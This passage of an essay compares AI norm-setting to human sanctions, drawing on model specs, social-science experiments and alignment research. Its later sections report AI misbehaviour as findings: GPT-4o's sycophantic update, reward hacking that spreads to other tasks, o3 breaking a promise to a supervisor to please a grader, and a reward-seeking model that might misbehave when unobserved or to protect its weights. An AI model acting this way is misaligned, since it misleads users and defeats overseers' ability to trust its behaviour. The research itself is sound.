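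The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The order of authority is fundamentally the same, and context can still override the weakest defaults. He thinks the contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, widened, even though these changes sound like a move toward Anthropic's approach.

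Mowshowitz also complains that the answers to many of the new examples are too obvious to show a model what to do in hard cases. If he is right, this is a significant weakness, because examples are largely what make a standard predictable. An example in which a chatbot declines to insult a ten-year-old teaches a model less than one about Dana's party would.

According to Mowshowitz, one rule in the new version requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. The model therefore does not judge for itself whether the setting is real. The reasoning about thresholds supports this rule, because a model usually loses little by being careful in a test but could do serious damage if it mistakes reality for one. Mowshowitz thinks the rule should also cover intended effects, which seems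 right, since they can do damage too.

Askell and colleagues wrote their document mainly for Claude, and they try to explain the reasons for any rule they want it to follow. OpenAI wrote its document mainly for people, so that employees, users and policymakers can debate what the company intends and tell whether a model's behavior is a mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their models don't yet fully behave as described.

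For a simple request to be roasted, the two approaches probably lead to the same reply. Under OpenAI's approach, the model complies because the user's request outranks the default. Under Anthropic's, Claude complies because it should work out what the user wants, taking the request neither too literally nor too liberally, and respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. The roast of Dana is harder because she hasn't asked for anything. Askell and colleagues distinguish the people whose instructions Claude should follow from others whose interests it should still consider. Dana is in the second group, so Claude has a reason to keep the jokes affectionate or to ask what she would find funny.

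### What instructions leave out

The comparison that Hadfield and others draw with incomplete contracts suggests that a developer who tried to write a fixed rule for every setting would fail. People leave gaps in contracts because they can't foresee everything, because covering every possibility would cost too much, and because a court can't verify some of the things they care about. A hospital can require a nurse to visit each patient twice a night, but it would struggle to enforce a clause that required her to be kind.

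Suppose an insurer tells its staff to begin by asking for the policy number and the date of the accident. If a customer writes that her husband died in the accident, a decent clerk will offer condolences first without being told to. A chatbot that follows the instructions literally will ask for the policy number. The insurer could add a rule about deaths, but it wouldn't cover a customer whose husband survived and lost a leg.

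A training reward has gaps too, and training can make them worse. If the insurer rewards its chatbot for processing claims quickly and doesn't measure courtesy, the training algorithm will favor leaving out the condolences. The same thing can happen with actions. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* mentions an assistant that responds to "clean up my desktop" by deleting all the files.

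A model has enough common sense to tell a stray phone from a candy wrapper, which is a reason to worry less that it will ignore what people want. Leibo and colleagues think a developer can just tell a model to behave as a human janitor would. They think the model is more likely to forget its role, as when a user talks it out of its instructions, than to be indifferent to what people want. That seems right for widely shared norms, such as offering condolences, which a model can predict very well. It is less reassuring when a norm is specific to one group or the training reward favors breaking it. In those cases, someone has to tell the model what counts as a breach.

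### Institutions that say what is punishable

Human societies face this question too. In 2012 Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast published a theory of social order that begins with classifying behavior as punishable or not. People in the theory are self-interested, and punishing others is a burden to them. Order depends on enough of them being willing to punish the same behavior.

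In a small band, people can reach agreement by talking. When the Ju/'hoansi mocked a man for showing off, they punished him and let everyone present know that showing off was wrong. But as a society grows, its members have more varied backgrounds, do more specialized work and face new situations, which makes agreement harder to reach. Suppose half a town refuses to trade with a merchant who charges interest, while the other half sees nothing wrong with charging it. The merchant still has plenty of customers, so the people who refuse go without his goods without changing what he does.

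Growing societies therefore add identifiable institutions, such as councils, courts and legislatures, that can settle what is punishable. According to Hadfield and Weingast, such an institution can coordinate people only if its decisions are, among other things, clear, general, stable and neutral. Otherwise people can't predict what their neighbors will punish. An institution like this can also change a norm without causing widespread confusion. A legislature can make seat belts compulsory, for example, and people adjust after a while.

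Developers have a similar coordination problem with their raters. If half reward a roast and the other half penalize it, the reward model will learn that roasts are about as good as polite replies, which neither half believes. Written guidelines with rulings on hard cases can make the raters' judgments consistent. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution that needs case law, because general principles can't anticipate every case.

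However, the theory gives little reason to expect a company to classify behavior fairly. In a society without a powerful state, an institution that makes unpopular decisions loses the volunteers who enforce them, so it has to pay attention to what people think. A company that trains its own model doesn't need volunteers to enforce its decisions. Users who disagree can complain or switch to another product, which is a much weaker check.

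Neutrality is a particular concern. In an article featured in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany credits Anthropic with being open about matters a company might find uncomfortable, including that, as he reads the constitution, Anthropic's own interests generally take precedence over those of users. People would not accept a court that put its own interests first. OpenAI has at least asked members of the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), but it still decides what to do with their answers.

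### Letting communities set their own norms

Leibo and colleagues would give more of these decisions to the people affected. They think people have real disagreements that argument will not remove, and that a society works because its members have ways to prevent and resolve conflicts, not because they ultimately share the same goals and merely misunderstand one another. If so, a developer who aligns a model with one set of values may be helping one group impose its values on others.

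One proposal is for each community to adjust its own copy of a model. It compares a chatbot to the moderator of an online forum, except that the chatbot moderates its own posts. A good moderator relies partly on written rules and partly on knowing how members talk to each other and how earlier disputes ended. No central developer could know the history of thousands of small communities, which is a good practical reason for the proposal.

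The obvious objection is that some communities have harmful norms, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that norms can stabilize bad behavior. If the members of a group punish anyone who breaks a norm, and also anyone who refuses to join in the punishment, each member is better off complying, whatever the norm is. In this way, a group could keep up a custom of mocking the one member who stutters, just as it could a custom of courtesy. Enforcement is therefore weak evidence that a norm is good for the people who enforce it, and even weaker evidence that it is good for outsiders.

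Legal systems limit what a group may decide for itself. American law lets a religious community shun members who dress immodestly, but doesn't let it beat children. A developer could also set a few limits that no community can change and let communities decide the rest. OpenAI already takes a similar approach by letting businesses and users change its defaults within fixed boundaries. Setting only a few limits would protect the variety that Leibo and colleagues care about, as long as the developer didn't add more whenever it disliked what a community did.

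The target's consent would be one reasonable limit on insults. A group of friends could decide that their chatbot should be rude to whoever is talking to it, but they could not authorize it to continue after one of them had asked it to stop, or to humiliate someone outside the group. The limit is fixed, but the chatbot would still need to judge the setting to apply it, because someone who types "stop it, you're killing me" during a roast usually wants more.

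## What happens when the people giving approval are flattered, biased or cruel?

Communities that shape their own chatbots have to trust their members' reactions, and people sometimes approve of the wrong things. Suppose the office worker reads the chatbot's roast of Dana aloud at the party and gives it a thumbs-up because the room laughed. Dana goes home humiliated, but she had no way to rate the roast. If a developer trains the model on that thumbs-up, the training reinforces the roast.

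Everyday sanctions among people have the same weakness. They often improve behavior, but they can also reward anger, punish generosity and maintain norms that hardly anyone believes in.

### Likes that teach outrage

A like on social media is similar to a thumbs-up for a chatbot. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) examined whether likes and shares teach people to express more outrage. The researchers trained a program on 26,000 labeled tweets to recognize moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's US Supreme Court confirmation hearings, and the rest about a passenger being forcibly removed from a United Airlines plane.

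If someone's outrage earned twice as many likes and shares as usual, the model predicted 2 to 3% more outrage from that person the next day. If each doubling had the same effect, even a thousandfold increase in likes and shares (about ten doublings) would predict only 22 to 34% more outrage. But the effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, so they may have learned more from likes and shares when they were new to Twitter.

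Brady and colleagues couldn't tell from the tweets alone whether likes caused the outrage, so they also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants read 12 tweets from a simulated network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect likes. When outraged tweets earned more likes, participants chose them more and more often, even if the 12 tweets had all been neutral. In one experiment, some participants got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those instead. Participants had an incentive to collect likes, so the experiments show that people can learn from likes but not how much they care about them in ordinary life.

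Participants who had read mostly outraged tweets favored outrage from their first choice, before they had received any likes, so hiding the likes would not have removed the influence of what they had read.

Cheng and colleagues found that people whose comments were well received did not go on to write better ones. Likes could still change what people express without improving how well they express it. Outrage can be useful, for example when it leads people to act against a real injustice. But likes depend partly on how many people see a post, and platforms use ranking algorithms to influence that for commercial reasons.

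### Punishing people for being generous

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a game in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, each player received 20 tokens and could put any number into a group project. Every token in the project earned 0.4 tokens for each of the four players, so it returned 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor. Each player ended the round with 20 tokens if everyone kept theirs and 32 if everyone contributed everything. In one version of the game, players could then anonymously pay one token to take three from another player.

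In every city, some players punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had. This antisocial punishment was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat. In some cities, people punished these players as harshly as those who had contributed less. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its players contributed (rank correlation −0.90). Average contributions ranged from 18 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities but made no significant difference in the other five.

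Revenge probably explains part of this. Players who lost tokens to punishment in one round tended to engage in more antisocial punishment in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but generous players were the most likely suspects. Some may also have resented generous players for making them look bad.

"Antisocial" is sometimes too harsh, since it covers a player who contributed five tokens and punished someone else who contributed five. As Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge, the punisher may simply have wanted everyone to contribute more. The cities with the most antisocial punishment had also contributed less from the first round, so it is unclear how much the punishment reduced cooperation and how much low cooperation led to the punishment.

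Antisocial punishment was less common in countries with a stronger rule of law and stronger disapproval of tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that informal sanctions may work better alongside trusted formal institutions. This is plausible, but a comparison of 16 groups of students can't establish it.

### Enforcing a norm without believing in it

In Willer, Kuwabara and Macy's *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009), 52 students tasted what they thought were three different nonalcoholic wines. Wines A and B were identical, and wine C was the same wine with vinegar added. Before rating them, each student saw the ratings of four other tasters, all simulated by a computer. These tasters praised A and rated B lower, on average, than C. After the student's turn, a fifth simulated taster dissented by giving A and B the same rating.

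Of the 51 students with usable data, 27 went along with the majority and rated B below A. The students then graded one another's skill at tasting. Those who had gone along graded the dissenter below the majority when the grades were public, but higher when the grades were private.

Some of the 27 may really have preferred A, since 11 students rated B above A even though the wines were identical and nobody had encouraged them to. But a sincere preference would not explain why the students who went along favored the dissenter in private.

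Willer and colleagues found a similar pattern when 76 students evaluated an essay that Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible. The students thought a Harvard professor had written it. They gave it an average of 1.56 out of 4 in private, but 2.73 in public after four simulated readers had praised it. Those who praised the essay graded its other admirers above a lone critic in public, but graded them about the same in private.

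Willer and colleagues think people enforce such norms to prove that their own conformity is sincere. In a third study, 45 students guessed the real opinion of someone who had publicly praised the essay. Their average guess was 7.7 out of 10 if he had also rated a critic of the essay as incompetent, and 6.3 if he had not. However, *Faking It Is Hard to Do* (Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2019) points out that audiences are often alert to this motive.

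People did not accept just any norm. In a small pilot, when the simulated tasters praised the wine with vinegar, the students refused to go along. False enforcement may therefore be most likely where quality is hard to judge, for example when people decide whether a joke is in good taste.

Being identifiable doesn't necessarily make people kinder either. In *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) analyzed 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions and found that people who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous commenters. People who choose to give their names may differ in other ways, but the finding counts against the common view that anonymity is the main cause of online cruelty.

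### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Someone who enjoys flattery approves of it sincerely, so private ratings don't solve the problem. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

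The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable replies, so it probably amplified the shift. The model's memory of past conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases.

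An invented example shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose a user asks whether to quit her job and open a food truck. An honest reply scores 8 on the primary reward and 5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the thumbs have a weight of w and the primary reward a weight of 1 − w, the totals are

honest: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w.

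Training favors the honest reply when the weight w is below 1/3 and the flattering one when w is above it. A developer who saw no harm at 0.2 might therefore be surprised by the result at 0.4.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

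The trial with users was a poor check on a reward that came from users. If people like flattery enough to give it a thumbs-up, they will probably also prefer the flattering model in a trial, so both signals will be wrong in the same way. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over problems with a model's behavior even when the numbers look good.

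This is OpenAI's own account, and the company changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the episode shows that a model can please its users in a trial and still behave in a way its developer considers unacceptable.

### Training on what users say next

A user's next message can be more informative than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and found that 26.5% of users' messages gave feedback on a reply or refined the request, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Follow-up messages may therefore encourage flattery less than thumbs-up ratings do, although users can also "correct" a model for disagreeing with them.

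In one method from Jin and colleagues, a model rewrites a reply in light of the user's follow-up. A reward model discards any rewrite it scores below the original, and another filter removes low-quality examples. Developers then train the model to prefer the remaining rewrites to the originals. The researchers wanted to exclude harmful feedback, requests that contradict earlier ones and signals that don't fit common expectations.

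When another judge filtered the users' messages by deciding which ones to trust, the method improved a small Llama model by 23.4 points on a test based on real users' conversations and 17.7 points on standard tests. Without the filters, the gains were only 2.5 and 3.3 points.

Even the filtered gains came only partly from users' feedback. In the test based on real conversations, an AI judge preferred the original Llama model's replies to ChatGPT's 32.5% of the time. This rose to 52.0% after training on rewrites that used the feedback. When the model instead wrote new replies without seeing the feedback, in an otherwise similar procedure, the figure still reached 46.3%. About 14 of the 20 points of improvement therefore didn't require the feedback.

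Filtering can also weaken the template by removing evidence of a community's norms when they differ from common expectations. If a group of friends wants to hear insults and the reward model scores polite replies higher, the filter will discard the reactions from which a model could have learned the group's norm.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train models without a reward model, applying Hübotter and colleagues' method of using feedback to find the faulty words in a model's answer. If a user complains "I said YES or NO only", the words after "yes" in the model's answer become less likely. The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from a curated part of WildChat. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% and Qwen3-4B from 37.9% to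 46.1%. Qwen3-4B got slightly worse at difficult mathematics and programming tasks.

The paper's theoretical analysis suggests that, under idealized assumptions, the method increases whatever the user privately values in a reply. Developers would want this if she values accuracy, but if she values agreement, the method will train the model to agree with her. Scores on a knowledge test held steady or rose slightly for three of the four models and barely changed for the fourth, so the models did not seem to pick up many false beliefs. But a model can know that a business plan is bad and still praise it, and none of the benchmarks tested for this.

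*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a cruder signal. A program subtracts a point if the user's next message contains a word like "incorrect" or "redo", and adds up to one point for a word like "thanks". It reduces the reward when the message seems only weakly related to the previous reply. Taken alone, this scoring would count "thanks for nothing" as praise. But the reward updates a profile of the user rather than the model's weights, so a scoring mistake or a user's taste for flattery should mainly affect that user's own conversations. Training a shared model on the same reactions would extend those effects to all users.

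### How dialect bias enters a reward

Raters can also penalize a way of speaking without meaning to. In 2019, Sap and others reported that toxicity classifiers, programs that flag offensive text, were more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) attributes such bias partly to the people who label the training data, who may not know the social context and may read ordinary features of the dialect as rude or obscene.

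Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models for a similar bias. They used a program to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, from mainstream American English into African American English. All 17 models chose the better reply less often after translation, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For example, one model scored a refusal higher when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored a reply that gave the number higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

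On these translated texts, all 17 models also scored replies in mainstream English higher, even when the prompt was in African American English. A chatbot trained with such a reward would learn to answer in mainstream English. Some speakers may want that, as Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English trusted a chatbot less when it used their dialect than when it used standard English. But these speakers presumably still want a chatbot to understand them as well as it understands other people.

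The translations are a weakness of the study. Reviewers found that when the program changed spelling to reflect pronunciation, it preserved meaning well but produced only moderately natural text, so awkward writing may partly explain the models' scores. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models preferred mainstream English, nine preferred African American English and two had no significant preference. But most of these texts were social media posts without prompts, whereas reward models normally score replies to prompts. A better test would use replies that speakers of the dialect had written to real prompts.

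No one has to intend this bias. Suppose that when two replies are equally good, 55% of raters choose the one in mainstream English because it sounds slightly more professional. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a gap of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.2, much smaller than the 4.6 for a misspelling. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so if a group contains three equally good replies in mainstream English and one in African American English, the last one gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had been far worse than the others. Real replies also differ in other ways, which weakens the effect, but a slight preference can add up over thousands of groups.

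Bias can also arise even if no rater is prejudiced. Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the datasets used to train reward models, so these models have had few chances to learn what a good reply in the dialect looks like.

### Which safeguard helps with which failure?

Adding judges helps when their errors are independent. If each of 101 judges has a 60% chance of recognizing the better reply, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if flattery reduces each judge's chance to 45%, that falls to about 16%. More judges amplify the effect of a shared bias and let a majority outvote the speakers of a minority dialect.

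Judges need to be varied as well as numerous. Jin and colleagues got better results with data from 1,268 users than with a similar amount from only ten, although they didn't test whether variety reduces bias. Judges should also work privately. The students in the wine study were fairer to the dissenter when nobody could see the grades they gave, and *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* suggests that visible condemnation may lead more people to join in until the punishment becomes excessive.

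Trained judges can notice faults that ordinary users overlook because they enjoy them. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that hadn't shown up in the trial with users. But there are fewer trained judges than users, they may not be able to say what is wrong, and managers can overrule them. They may also share a professional idea of good English, in which case training could make their bias against a dialect more consistent.

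Delaying judgment until the outcome is known should help most with flattery. The user who wanted to open a food truck can judge the advice better after a year in business. But people whose plans failed may not come back to say so. Suppose 100 people follow flattering advice and 20 succeed. If half of those who succeed answer a survey, but only a tenth of those who fail, the developer will hear from ten satisfied users and eight unhappy ones. The advice will seem to have worked 56% of the time, when it actually worked 20% of the time. Outcomes may also reflect luck, and many speech norms have no later outcome to check. Nor will waiting a year make a rater who dislikes a dialect judge it fairly.

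Written standards can require judges to ignore dialect and to mark down flattery even when they enjoy it. But OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the update, and this did not help because no required test checked for sycophancy. A biased reward model may also apply a fair standard unfairly.

Whichever safeguards a developer chooses, the check before release should not rely on the same kind of approval as the training reward. To test for flattery, a developer could show a chatbot the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a competitor's, and see whether its verdict changes. To test for dialect bias, she could compare the scores for the same reply written in two dialects. Neither test would catch a roast that delights the office worker and humiliates Dana. To catch that, the developer would need judges who read the jokes from the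 target's point of view.

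## Does the behavior last when no one can sanction it?

All the checks on a chatbot discussed so far need a person or a program to judge what it writes. Suppose the chatbot in the work chat also keeps notes on each employee, which it reads before answering but nobody else opens. If it writes that the employee who asked about last quarter's figures "asks dumb questions", no colleague will respond with silence and no rater will give the note a low score.

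A person may keep to a norm even when they expect no sanction, which is called internalization. This would be useful in a model because developers can't read everything their models write, especially when a model works alone for hours. So it matters whether sanctions produce internalization in people, and whether a training reward can produce it in a model.

### Blame and blameworthiness

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), the philosopher Adam Smith argued that people dread blame and also dread deserving it, even if nobody will ever find out. They judge their own conduct by imagining how it would look to an impartial spectator, someone who knows the facts and has no stake in the matter. The colleague who typed "that's a dumb question" could avoid blame by checking who can read the chat, but checking wouldn't keep him from deserving it, because the spectator he imagines knows what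 he wrote.

The two aims also conflict when other people disapprove of the wrong things. If his teammates mock him for spending time on newcomers' questions, fear of blame gives him a reason to stop, while the spectator would tell him to carry on. Internalizing a norm in Smith's sense can therefore lead someone to defy the group that taught it to him. Developers should want a chatbot to have some of this independence when its users reward flattery.

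Smith thought that people develop their imagined spectator by living with others. He argued that someone who grew up entirely alone could no more judge his own character than the beauty of his own face, because he would lack the mirror that other people's reactions provide. He also thought that the imagined spectator often needs a real one to wake him up. On this view, sanctions first form a person's judgment and later correct it from time to time. This is a favorable account of what the template might achieve, but it is a philosopher's description of moral experience, and a developer can't learn from it which reactions would form such judgment in a machine.

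### Imagined approval

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a mechanism that could do much of what the spectator does. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with a built-in reward function, in which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. Part of this function, which he calls Approval Reward, makes us feel good when someone paying attention to us seems happy, and bad when they seem unhappy. The effect generalizes to times when we are alone and imagine what a friend or idol would think.

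Byrnes thinks this probably happens thousands of times a day. In his view, someone who saves for three months to buy a car usually gets a reward immediately, even though she seems to be accepting something unpleasant now for a reward later. She is proud of her plan and tells her friends about it, or at least imagines doing so. Similarly, an employee who deletes an insult from his private notes might feel a little pride at once, though nobody will ever praise him for it.

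The mechanism depends on thoughts being able to trigger the reward. In most reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the learner's actions or their results. Byrnes imagines someone secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He expects that the robot would come to want people to notice it following the rules, rather than take pride in following them, and that it would deceive people where that worked just as well.

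The same mechanism could explain why people have desires about their own desires, such as wanting candy and wishing they didn't. Byrnes argues that an ordinary reward-driven agent would have no reason to wish its desires were different, because wanting something is worthwhile to it only as a way of getting that thing. But a person can feel bad about having a desire that her friends would look down on, even if she never acts on it.

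This theory is speculative. Nobody has identified the brain circuit that would produce Approval Reward, and most of the support for it comes from everyday observation and introspection. Approval Reward also doesn't explain on its own how people began to punish one another, because punishing a rule-breaker wins approval only where people already see punishment as a sign of good values. Byrnes proposes that people first get angry with anyone who makes their lives worse. In his account, others then learn to read that anger as a sign of what the angry person cares about, after which showing anger can win approval.

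Byrnes thinks that imagined approval would still have at least a small effect in the short term on someone who was certain of getting away with it, because the situation resembles earlier ones in which she got caught. Similarly, a person sitting on a sealed box with a large spider inside may stay nervous even though she knows it can't get out. But people get used to spiders in boxes, so the comparison also suggests that the effect could wear off.

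### Would it carry over to advanced AI?

Byrnes writes that advanced AI based on language models may show some of the effects of Approval Reward, because these models learn so much from imitating people. Pessimists reply that such behavior is fake, brittle or unstable and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes doesn't take a side, partly because he doesn't expect language models to develop into AI with fully general human abilities.

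He does expect this of systems that learn mainly by reinforcement, and he thinks they will have no Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately write it into the reward function. Nobody yet knows how to do that. Researchers haven't worked out the details of how it works in people, and a machine would not grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. Competition between developers might also discourage them from trying. The third kind is an idealized agent that maximizes some measure of success, and he doubts that Approval Reward can even be expressed in that framework.

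Successfully giving a machine the human desire for admiration could be dangerous. People who want admiration sometimes lie to get it, and a much more capable system with the same desire might manipulate people into admiring it. If people are honest partly because they can imagine getting caught, a system powerful enough to ensure it was never caught would lose that reason to be honest.

There is a good reply to the last point, and Byrnes takes it seriously. People can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon hero, whom they cannot deceive or manipulate. Someone who takes pride in honesty may also avoid a lie that the other person wouldn't mind, or tell an unwelcome truth even though it will make her less popular. Neither motive depends on the chance of being caught. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive a large imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions, which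 he hasn't fully worked out.

Another reply is that a model may not need an innate drive. People who treat a sanction as a lesson can keep following it after the sanctions stop, like the student who went on writing clear sentences after graduating. A language model's training data includes many descriptions of people doing the right thing in private, and the model can imitate them without feeling proud. Today's leading systems fall between the first two of Byrnes's cases, since they begin by imitating people and then go through more and more reinforcement learning. The practical question is whether this later training preserves what the model learned from people or replaces it.

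### One reward, several lessons

A reward makes similar replies more likely, but it doesn't determine what counts as similar. If a model gets a high score for a tactful note, it could learn to be tactful, to write whatever raters like, or just to put certain phrases in notes. All three fit the training data, and they lead to different behavior only in situations that the training didn't cover.

Askell and colleagues raise a version of this worry in Claude's constitution. Suppose a developer trains a model always to recommend professional help when a user brings up an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the user. Though the rule seems harmless, the model might come to represent itself as a system that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to, and then act accordingly in conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

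Research on reward hacking provides evidence that models draw broad lessons of this kind. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on training tasks also behaved badly in other situations. Ye and Steinhardt point out in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) that this happened even though no one had included examples of bad behavior in the training data. The bad behavior spread less when the instructions described the cheating as permitted.

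One explanation is that permission changes what the act implies. A model that cheats against its developer's wishes may learn that it does things it shouldn't, whereas a model that cheats with permission learns only that cheating is fine in this exercise. Similarly, people don't consider someone a bully for insulting a friend who asked to be roasted. However, a change in the model's picture of itself is only a hypothesis about why the method works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler explanation, that permission narrows the gap between what the developer intends and what the training rewards. It also calls the method only a partial remedy, since a model trained this way can still generalize badly.

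Permission also has a drawback, as the fines at the day-care centers suggest. Telling a model that it may cheat does not stop it from cheating during training. It only limits what else the model learns from cheating, so the developer still has to fix the task.

Good behavior can also spread beyond the situations used in training. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction improved models' results on a range of other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate this with openly available models. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, using about 51,000 replies in total. The model improved in areas that the training had left out and became harder to push into playing a harmful character.

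The gains were much weaker with two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their artificial training data may not have been good enough for these models, and that newer models have less room to improve. So broad improvement seems possible but not automatic. All of these tests also measure behavior that somebody scores, so a model could do well because it has become more truthful or because it has become better at working out which answers score well.

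### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Højmark and colleagues call the second possibility reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader could be a reward model in training, a program that scores a test, or a monitor that checks the model's behavior in use. A model can earn high rewards without being a reward-seeker, just as a kind person can win approval without trying to. In Smith's terms, a pure reward-seeker acts to avoid blame, whether or not the blame is deserved.

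Observers usually can't tell from a model's behavior whether it is a reward-seeker or shares the developer's aims, because both act identically when the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues compare this to a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but had learned to run to the right, which became clear only when someone moved the coin.

They therefore changed what models believed about their graders by training the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, training manuals and meeting transcripts, which presented the graders' preferences as established facts. The documents described what each party wanted but never how AI models behaved, so the models had no example to imitate. Stating the preferences in a prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognize it as a test,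 as some did when the researchers tried it. One reasoned that it should side with users because that was what the graders would reward.

The first experiments used trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Telling a model only about the grader's taste would be ambiguous, since the model might infer that users share it. The documents therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones, while a second copy learned the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies used double quotation marks, the gap is

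ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

The gap is positive when the models' behavior favored the grader and negative when it favored users. Using odds instead of percentages allows a fair comparison between rare and common habits. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). The method identified the right party each time on a set of short programming tasks.

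They then tested saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. This suggests that training increased the grader's influence in particular, not just the model's readiness to act on anything it read.

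In another experiment, which involved a speech norm, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, a late copy of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, it did so 9% of the time. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. By the formula above, the gap grew from about 0.75 in the earlier copy to 4.2 in the late one.

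The late model kept its word in 91% of cases, more often than the earlier model did under either set of documents, but it seems to have done so largely because it believed that honesty would score well. A developer who saw only that it broke its word in 9% of cases would think it was fairly trustworthy.

Both sets of documents discuss honesty at length, which may itself have made the models more honest. The earlier copy broke its promise less often after reading either set than before. The late copy already broke its promise most of the time, and its rate hardly changed when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, so they didn't teach it to break promises. All the tests involved coding, and Højmark and colleagues think the same model could be a reward-seeker there and behave differently in ordinary conversation.

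Other evidence is consistent with this. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two copies of o3 mentioned a grader in their written reasoning 30 to 32% of the time. In one example, the user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that a grader would reward an even one. The late copy decided to ignore the user. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward what the grader would reward from 33 to 86 percentage points.

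However, reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published copies from before and after its reinforcement learning. This was one person's course project, and Olmo differs from o3 in many ways, so both findings can be right. If they are, it would be worth finding out what protected Olmo.

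### What a reward-seeker does when nobody is looking

Højmark and colleagues point out that when a reward-seeker believes no grader is present, the approval it was pursuing is undefined, so it has no clear guide for how to act. It might carry on as usual out of habit, or it might do something its developer would never have allowed. If it wanted approval only to serve another goal, such as avoiding changes to its weights, it would have no reason to keep behaving well once nobody could change them.

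Penalizing a model's mistakes may not help much either. Suppose a developer finds the note about "dumb questions" and trains the model not to write such remarks. The model could learn that the remark was unkind, or it could learn that somebody reads the notes. In the second case it will write kinder notes, and the developer will have no sign that anything is wrong.

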